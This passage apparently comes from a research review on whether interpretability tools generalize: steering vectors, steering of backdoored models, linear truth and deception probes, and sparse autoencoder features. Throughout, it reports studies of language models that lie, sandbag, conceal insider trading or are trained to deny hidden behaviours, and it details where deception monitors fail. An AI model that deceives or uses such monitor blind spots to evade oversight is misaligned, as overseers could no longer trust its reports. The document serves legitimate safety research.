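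The best number of heads also depended on the task. Translation into English worked best with relatively few heads, but translation from English worked better with 64 or 128 than with 32 or fewer.

These results show that a handful of heads, selected this way, is not enough in every model. They do not prove that Mistral spreads the task over half of its heads, because the vector would also need many heads if the ranking placed some important ones too low. The ranking depends on the method used. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads with a different measure, and on one language task only 2 of its 10 heads matched those from the original procedure.

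Choosing heads separately for each task does not always solve the problem either. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selected 16 to 80 heads per task, depending on model size. Function vectors and task vectors appeared to capture similar information about the task, but the researchers could not get function vectors to work in any Gemma 3 model. Da Silva and colleagues had already found poor results in the largest Gemma 2 model.

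### Where models differ

Task vectors were more dependable in large models, working reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Among smaller models, they did well on every task in GPT-J, as in the original paper, but failed on many tasks in Qwen 2 7B. Size may help, but the seven large models all came from two developers' families, Llama and Qwen, because software changes prevented Da Silva and colleagues from testing task vectors on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

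Post-training turns a base model into a chat assistant. On average, function vectors worked better in post-trained models than in the corresponding base models, while task vectors usually worked equally well or worse. Results from a base model therefore don't reliably predict results even in the chat version of the same model.

The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often scored high at their best layer but low on average across all layers, so a user who reused the best layer from another model could easily conclude that the method does not work.

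*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a way to choose which layer to steer. It uses the logit lens to measure how well each layer already predicts the right answer. This measure correlated with the effect of steering in all 12 combinations of model and family tested, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.93. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. Steering at the middle layer also failed in a small OLMo 2 model.

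The logit lens may not help with every kind of vector. It detected nothing in roughly the first three quarters of each model's layers, yet function vectors work best in early and middle layers and lose most of their effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues suggested that a function vector starts a computation that later layers must finish. If so, the vector must be added before the answer becomes readable.

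Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and heads, vocabulary, type of attention and other design choices, but found no clear pattern that would explain why the models differ so much. One hypothesis was that the second stage of training, which many newer models go through, might cause the late rise in answer probabilities that makes DoLa ineffective. OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from different points in training, and the late rise was already present after 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage. This is evidence against the hypothesis for OLMo, but it could still be true of other models.

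Some steering results do extend across models: researchers have found directions tied to refusal in many model families.

### Steering backdoored models

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested 16 models with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model to appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

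Researchers built one direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. This result does not contradict the post, because Anthropic had proposed the probe for detecting sleeper agents rather than steering models.

No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the model. A steering direction built from the trigger worked better, but Harabor and colleagues point out that a user who suspects a backdoor would not know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

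Finding the trigger first is not a dependable solution. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that some techniques can detect that a model has been tampered with, but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Other forms of steering may still work. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) propose one for repairing backdoored models in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, and the failure of one probe direction in fairly small models does not rule it out.

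## Do truth and deception probes work outside their training data?

Probes raise the same question as steering vectors, but their failures are harder to notice. A lie detector that misses a lie gives the same output as when there is no lie, whereas a steering vector that fails leaves the model's behaviour visibly unchanged.

The first truth probes classified short statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. *Truth is Universal*, by Bürger and colleagues, extended the approach to negated statements. But most of this research used statements that people had written for the purpose, whereas a deception monitor has to classify text that the model itself produces, often in situations where there is an incentive to mislead.

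### From false statements to deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on prompts adapted from the honesty prompts of Zou and colleagues. Each factual statement was supplied as the model's reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to tell the two instructions apart, using the activations at every token of the reply except the last five.

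In Llama 3.3 70B, this simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on much more complicated deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for one that would flag 1% of replies to everyday requests from a collection called Alpaca. According to Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who re-implemented the method in *Did you lie?*, the original paper reported a recall of at least 96% at this threshold. None of the three had worked on that paper.

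The replicators could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. According to the paper, the token scores within each reply are averaged, and the threshold is set so that 1% of ordinary replies exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all replies and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens exceeded it, which gives long replies more weight. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be higher than the original, which must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. The error does not affect the AUROC.

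### Lies of other kinds

Later tests in other models gave lower scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on instruction pairs. These probes were nearly perfect on data of the same kind, and most scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, one of the sets Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used. On the role-play set, the best probe scored 0.706, compared with 0.964 for the original probe in Llama 3.3 70B.

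The larger model may represent truth more clearly, but the two sets also differ. The honest and deceptive examples in AI Liar contain identical answers and differ only in the system prompt, as in the training data, so a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. In the role-play set, the answers themselves differ.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the role-play set in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other sets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model was asked to confirm whether it had traded on inside information, 0.706 on its written reports of the trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on each of these sets scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the role-play data had led the first probe to a direction that did not generalize.

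Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, Liars' Bench, which has 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, all produced by four open-weight models. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie, which excludes honest mistakes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original results, probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance on most of the datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

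In the hardest dataset, the model answers questions about hazardous topics, such as weapons, by claiming not to know something it has stated elsewhere. In Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. When Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at the model's middle layer, the AUROC rose to 0.936, but at the benchmark's threshold the probe detected none of the 139 lies.

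Even the 0.936 partly reflects the wording of the replies. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest replies are not. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues also compared lies with honest denials that had exactly the same wording. The probe scored 0.779 on these, while only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. The probe therefore detected something beyond the wording, but much less than 0.936 suggests.

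In the same model, probes trained on each of six datasets averaged 0.983 on their own dataset and 0.732 on the other five. Six of the 30 transfers were worse than chance.

### Models trained to lie

Most of these lies come from models prompted or pressured to lie. Cooney and colleagues also studied models whose lies came from training. They first tested four detectors on prompted lies in 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Chance is 0.5. The instruction-pair probe had a median of 0.84, and all four detectors tended to do better in more capable models.

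The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version, for instance, assumes the user is a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. On these models, the median for the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The median for the researchers' own probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

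The instruction-pair probe still performed at chance when the researchers used a prompt to produce the same behaviour in an ordinary Qwen model, while their own probe reached 0.85. So the instruction-pair probe failed on this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt, while the researchers' probe failed mainly when it came from training.

A language model that judged the full transcript, including the written reasoning, scored highest on the trained models, at 0.82. This comparison favours the judge because Cooney and colleagues had removed the trained models' responses when the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

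They had filtered the responses this way because a model trained to say something false may no longer represent the truth, in which case there is no lie to detect. They found limited evidence that earlier models of this kind held the beliefs the models were supposedly lying about. Prompted datasets have similar problems. When the researchers used another language model to check one part of Liars' Bench, it disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. Some of the poor results on that benchmark may therefore be due to incorrect labels.

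### Fifteen personas with false beliefs

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) re-tested eight published probes with a different kind of falsehood. Short system prompts made the models adopt 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. Five personas are contemporary (such as a flat-earther), five are fictional (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five are historical (such as a Ptolemaic astronomer).

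The researchers asked each persona roughly 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs are wrong, and put the same questions to the model as an ordinary assistant. They kept only the questions that the assistant answered correctly and the persona answered incorrectly in all three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B). The first author checked the results by hand. That left 1,486 questions with two answers from each model, or 8,916 responses.

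The eight probes differ mainly in their training data:

- The truth probe learned from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, following Marks and Tegmark's work and *Truth is Universal*. The researchers also adapted it to chat conversations, so the results have nine rows for earlier probes.
- LAT is the method of Zou and colleagues, applied to instructions to be honest or untruthful.
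- The instruction-pair probe is the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described above.
- The role-play probe, from the same team, learned from stories in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.
- The "Did you lie?" probe is the one by Cooney and colleagues.
- The DolusChat probe, by Cundy and Gleave, learned from nearly 130,000 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt.
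- The "helpful AI" probe, from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, is the difference between answering yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?"
- The "being deceptive" probe, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, is the same kind of difference for the question "Are you being deceptive?"

In the first test, every correct answer followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and every false answer followed a persona prompt. Most of the probes did well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, but a detector that only recognised the prompt would have scored a perfect 1.

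The second test removes this shortcut by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, the flat-earther prompt comes before one answer that the Earth is round and another that it is flat. The prompt no longer indicates which answer is true, so a probe has to respond to the answer itself.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) had no such control. Its probe for lies about geography had a perfect AUROC on lies about science and history, with only 12 facts per subject. However, all the lies came after the same role-play instructions, and all the honest answers came after short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the instructions.

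These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, including three further tests and a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Truth, adapted to chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| LAT | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
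| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Helpful AI" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Being deceptive" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

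With the same persona prompt, the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the "Did you lie?" probe from 0.901 to 0.328. The DolusChat probe hardly changed, perhaps because each of the true and false replies in its training data followed the same system prompt. The instruction-pair probe learned from identical replies that followed different instructions, so it was not trained to tell two replies apart.

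Losing the clue from the prompt does not fully explain these failures. When the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, which also gives no clue, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.819 and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. The true answer is natural for an assistant, but for a flat-earther it is unlikely and goes against the instructions. Some of the probes may therefore respond to how likely or obedient an answer is instead of whether it is true.

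These false answers are lies under some definitions but not others. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the ordinary assistant's answer as a lie, because a false answer can harm a user whatever the reason for it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to detect deception, and a model playing a flat-earther on request is arguably not deceiving anyone. Their probe's low score is strong evidence against using it to find false answers, but weaker evidence against using it to detect deception.

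### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

The researchers built three more tests to find out what the probes respond to. In each, a possible confounder points to the false answer.

In the likelihood test, the model plays a question game in which false answers earn points. The conversation contains many rounds with false answers, which makes another false answer far more likely than a true one. A probe that treats likely answers as true will rank the false answer above the true one.

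In the persona-belief test, the model is asked to play a character such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, which separates the persona's belief from any instruction to express it.

The compliance test uses formatting instructions. A prompt might pair the sum 7 + 6 with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape alone does not indicate which answer is true.

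In Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on compliance, most of them far below. The exception, the "being deceptive" probe, scored 0.956, but its predictions were almost completely reversed on persona belief and on the first persona test, so its high compliance score is hardly a success.

The test may exaggerate the problem for some probes. The DolusChat probe reads the last token of the answer, which in this test may be the closing bracket. That would be the worst place to read, because the answers in this test differ in whether their brackets are correct.

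Results also varied between models:

| Probe | Same persona prompt, Gemma 3 | Same persona prompt, Gemma 4 | Compliance, Gemma 3 | Compliance, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.823 | 0.626 | 0.050 | 0.514 |
| Truth, adapted to chat | 0.668 | 0.215 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| LAT | 0.201 | 0.547 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Instruction pairs | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Role-play | 0.751 | 0.838 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
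| "Did you lie?" | 0.595 | 0.171 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| DolusChat | 0.934 | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| "Helpful AI" | 0.116 | 0.916 | 0.492 | 0.970 |
| "Being deceptive" | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.082 | 0.551 |
| New probe | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on DolusChat scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama, 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that tracks compliance in one model and truth in another. The instruction-pair probe, LAT and the chat version of the truth probe scored well below chance on compliance in all three models.

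Compliance also explains the persona results poorly. In Llama, DolusChat had the worst compliance score of any probe but the best score among earlier probes with the same persona prompt. Across the nine earlier probes in Llama, the rank correlation between compliance scores and same-persona-prompt scores is about −0.2, which is close to none for so few probes. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 with the same persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude from this result that other confounders probably remain to be found.

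### When two labels agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a confounder can reverse a truth probe's output. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should report that number to an ally and the opposite number to a rival.

If the training data contain only conversations with allies, the true number t and the expected answer a are always equal. A probe for t and a probe for a are then the same probe, and nothing in the data can show which of the two it follows. With a rival, a = 1 − t, so every positive example for one label is a negative example for the other. The same scores therefore give

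AUROC for a = 1 − AUROC for t

In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to deceive rivals, the probe's AUROC in conversations with rivals was 0.006 for the truth, and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had a perfect AUROC for the truth on the same activations, so the first probe's failure did not mean that the model had lost or hidden the information. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples. It may also have only read a stored copy of the prompt, which states the secret number.

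A probe that does well on held-out data of the same kind as its training data can still fail on other data. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama 3.1 8B, trained on conversations with allies under different system prompts. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### A probe trained against the confounders

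Von Klinski and colleagues designed their new probe's training data to break this kind of agreement between labels. They combined the truth probe's data, in chat form, with questions about chemical symbols where the prompt dictates the answer. For example, the model might be told always to answer No and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label Yes as true, although No is more likely and follows the instruction.

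The new probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance in Llama are expected, because the researchers trained it to ignore these confounders. The persona results are better evidence of generalization, since the training data contained no personas. The new probe scored at least 0.900 in every model, both with different prompts and with the same persona prompt. But DolusChat did better with the same persona prompt in Gemma 3, where the new probe reached only 0.693 for the persona of a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

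The choice of token mattered as much as the training data. The original truth probe reads the last token of a statement. Reading the token that marks the end of the reply instead raised its score from 0.628 to 0.900 with different prompts in Llama. Adapting the training data to chat didn't change that score, but adding the forced answers raised it to 0.98. The choice of token therefore largely explains the original probe's poor result, as it does for the RFM steering vectors.

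Lennart Bürger, the first author of *Truth is Universal*, also co-wrote the re-test, which documents the failure of his earlier approach. That negative result is more credible because he had no obvious reason to want it. For the other published probes, the re-test is independent, but its authors were also introducing a competing probe. Their paper reports only AUROCs, with no false negative rate at any threshold, and does not test the new probe on insider trading, sandbagging or models trained to lie.

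### Different kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest that models contain some truth directions that work for many kinds of statement and others that work for only a few. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

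The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic kind, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who had impressive qualifications. In the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies because they go against what the user expects.

A probe trained on these inverted expectations transferred even worse to the five ordinary kinds of truth, scoring about 0.28. A low score is expected because the probe had learned to label true statements as lies. If it had followed only literal truth, it would have scored close to zero.

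A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so at least one direction works for all these kinds of truth and lying, even though training on one kind often fails to find it. But the researchers tested the probe on new examples from the same datasets, so the result does not show that it would detect a kind of lie missing from its training.

Ying and colleagues could also explain almost all the differences in transfer (R² = 0.98) with a measure of similarity between two probes. If w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the similarity is

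w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This measure is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the second probe is nearly perfect on its own data, a first probe with similar scores must also do well on that data, so the close fit is less surprising than it seems. The measure also can't be used to predict how well a probe will work on an unfamiliar kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

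### One general detector or several targeted ones?

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most rather than keep looking for a universal probe. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truths, along with other variations on the honesty prompt. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 9B.

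| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | — |
| One probe for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the set of facts in the replies. The figures were similar in Llama 3.3 70B.

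The true advantage of targeted probes is smaller than the difference between 0.032 and 0.108. For each dataset, the researchers picked the best of many targeted probes by its results on that same dataset, so some of the gain is due to chance. They chose the single probe using only 150 examples from three of the ten datasets, and a broader sample might have led them to a better one.

Natarajan and colleagues addressed part of this problem by generating new examples of each kind of deception, so they knew in advance which probe matched. The matching probe did better than the original one for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the top three for only eight, compared with about three expected by chance. Choosing the matching probe in advance therefore helps, though less reliably than one would expect from the gain of 0.108.

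Training one probe on broader data is an alternative to training separate probes. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on five of their six datasets and tested it on the sixth, it averaged 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. This is better evidence for a general detector than the joint training by Ying and colleagues, because the probe was not trained on the test dataset.

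More varied training data does not always help, however. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the instruction-pair probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose in some models and fell sharply in others. This is evidence against using the varied data to train one general probe, but it does not test whether a probe trained for one kind of lie can detect that kind.

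Another approach uses no examples of lies. Al Zami and colleagues had models play honest and deceptive characters, then used the difference between the average activations as a detector. In Llama, the detector's average AUROC when transferred between datasets was 0.916. It also beat ordinary single-dataset probes in Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen it scored 0.453, below both chance and the ordinary probes. The researchers had added some of the characters because an earlier version did badly on the denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench, so that benchmark had already influenced the method's design.

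Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds for six detectors so that each flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset, a stricter standard than flagging 1% of everyday replies. None of the detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on average in any of the four models.

The choice between general and targeted probes depends mainly on whether the user knows what kind of lie to expect. A company worried about a model concealing its abilities can build a probe for that and test it on suitable examples. Someone monitoring for any kind of deception would have to run many targeted probes, and their false alarms would add up. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of honest replies independently, together they would flag about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The real figure would probably be lower because many of the probes by Natarajan and colleagues give similar scores. But keeping the total at 1% would still require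 stricter thresholds, which would make each probe miss more lies.

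## Do sparse autoencoders contain the concepts, and do their features fire when they should?

Most of the probes above needed labelled examples, whereas an SAE supplies thousands or millions of features without them. A user still needs one of those features to represent the right concept and to fire when it should. If a second training run would not find the same feature, it may be a product of the first run rather than part of how the language model works.

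### Concept coverage

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some features responded to a concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

The researchers also checked how much was missing from the features. They took sets of concepts with known members and gave the model a short prompt naming each member, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". Claude described the texts that activate each of the five features with the highest values on the prompt's last token. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept or part of it.

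Claude could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To find out which concepts were missing, the researchers repeated the check with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones often had none. In all three SAEs, the chance that a concept had a feature passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that ever fire.

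The number of working features, N, can be much smaller than the size of the dictionary. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest SAE never fired, compared with 65% in the largest. The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but its 12 million working features were only about 11 times as many. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would have had roughly an even chance of getting a feature in that SAE. For the same chance, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features, if the rule holds that far beyond the sizes tested.

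Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, contains a similar estimate. Claude's knowledge included small coffee shops and street intersections in San Francisco, while the SAE had features for only some of the neighbourhoods. Because each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a complete dictionary might need at least a hundred times as many features.

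That estimate assumes that every place has its own feature, but the model could also identify a place through a combination of features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together are enough to identify New York City. The activations may therefore contain the information even when a place has no feature of its own, though the user then lacks a ready-made detector for it.

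The 60% figure also rests on a lenient test, since a borough counted as covered if a suitable feature fired on one prompt that named it. The feature might not fire on other texts about the borough. The frequency rule comes from concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. Nobody can count occurrences of deception in the same way, so the rule offers little help in estimating whether a dictionary covers deception.

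### Why top examples do not reveal misses

A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which it fires most strongly. If the feature fails to fire on a text where it should, its activation there is zero, so that text never appears among those used for the label.

Suppose, as a realistic example, that a collection contains 1,000 passages about neuroscience, and a feature fires on 200 of them and on 10 others. The feature's precision, the share of flagged passages that are about neuroscience, is 200/210, or 95%. Its recall, the share of neuroscience passages it flags, is only 20%. The 20 passages that activate it most strongly could still all be about neuroscience, so a reader would naturally label it a neuroscience feature.

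In their main test of four showcase features, Templeton and colleagues used only texts on which the feature was active. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the feature's label for roughly 1,000 activations of each feature, and the strongest activations matched very well. The researchers described this as a test of specificity and did not claim to have measured recall.

Two months later, three members of the same team tested recall, which they called sensitivity, and reported the results in Anthropic's research notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each concept. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the feature fired on any token in each one. There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, failed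 to fire on most of the relevant snippets. For instance, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system.

Some of the original authors wrote this follow-up, so it is not an independent test. Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results from a lab meeting. A language model classified which snippets were relevant, and people only spot-checked the results.

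Other features often fired on the snippets that the showcase features missed. One tended to fire near the word "brain". The SAE may therefore split a broad topic among several related features. A user could combine them, but would first have to find them all. Even the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining features.

### Feature absorption

SAE training itself causes some of the missed cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* with the first letter of a word, a concept whose true cases are easy to list. They mostly used the Gemma Scope SAEs, which they had not helped to develop.

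No SAE classified first letters as well as linear probes did, although for each letter one or two features stood out as similar to that letter's probe. Judged by its top examples, an SAE with such features would seem to cover the alphabet. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

In one SAE, the main feature for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

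A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. On the word "short", the SAE has to rebuild p + c. It can do so in two ways:

- With separate features for p and c, both fire with a value of 1, and the penalty on the sum of the values is 2.
- If the "short" feature has the direction (p + c)/√2, it can rebuild p + c alone with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41.

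The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the second has a lower penalty. It also uses one active feature instead of two, so SAEs that limit the number of active features have the same problem. Combining the directions causes no reconstruction error because "short" always starts with S. If c sometimes occurred without p, the combined direction would wrongly add p in those cases.

The researchers confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of cases, occur only together with another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, giving it a false negative rate of 5/25, or 20%, even though its direction was correct.

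In the real SAE, the "short" feature pointed only slightly in the probe's direction (cosine similarity 0.12), but it fired about five times as strongly as the S feature normally does, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing the feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the first-letter information, although someone monitoring only the S feature would have missed it.

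Feature splitting divides a concept into a few recognisable parts. One SAE, for example, had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lower-case l, and a user could simply monitor both. In absorption, by contrast, the general feature fails to fire on a seemingly arbitrary set of words, each handled by its own feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features or fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also cannot detect absorption in the last third of Gemma 2 2B's layers, where the model has already moved the information to another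 token.

First letters are convenient to test, but they are an unusual concept because any word that starts with S could be an exception. But many concepts that a safety monitor would need, such as deception or bias, also have specific forms that always imply the general concept.

Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on 1% to 10% of the usual data often had less absorption than those trained on all of it.

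### Sensitivity without a label

When a feature labelled "brain sciences" doesn't fire on a passage about axons, the label may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable even on the kind of text it responds to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolated the second explanation by testing features without their labels. They showed a language model 15 texts on which a feature fires and asked it to write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

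Most interpretable features fired on more than half of the new texts. In a Gemma Scope SAE with 1 million features, 1,347 of the features tested had good interpretability scores, meaning that a description of each one predicted well where it would fire. Of these, only 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer, though the paper describes this as "many" features. A user who picks a feature with a clear description will usually get one that recognises close variations of its own examples.

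Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million, so the average false negative rate roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. The same trend appeared across seven types of SAE, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed to avoid problems that come with larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary may therefore cover more concepts, but its average feature may be less reliable.

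The low scores do not seem to come from badly written test texts. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

These false negative rates are probably underestimates for most practical purposes. The researchers excluded features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. Together, these rules removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the largest ones. The method can also miss absorption. If a feature for words starting with S never fires on "short", that word will not be among the 15 examples, and the language model may never write a test text that includes it.

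Anthropic's results are therefore much worse largely because the standard was different. A feature can be reliable on texts like its own examples and still miss most of what its label covers. This may also partly explain why labelled features scored poorly at detection in AxBench.

### Competition for a limited number of places

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) identified another cause of false negatives in TopK SAEs. Instead of penalizing feature values, a TopK SAE scores every feature and lets only the k highest-scoring ones fire. A feature just above the cutoff can stop firing if a small change in wording raises another feature's score above its own.

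The September 2026 study measured sensitivity, or how often a feature that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase. In SAEs for the small model GPT-2, the researchers varied the number of features and k separately. For rare features, average sensitivity was 0.645 with k = 32, 0.591 with k = 64 and 0.497 with k = 128. Quadrupling the number of features made almost no difference. Raising k improved reconstruction, however, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have produced the least sensitive features.

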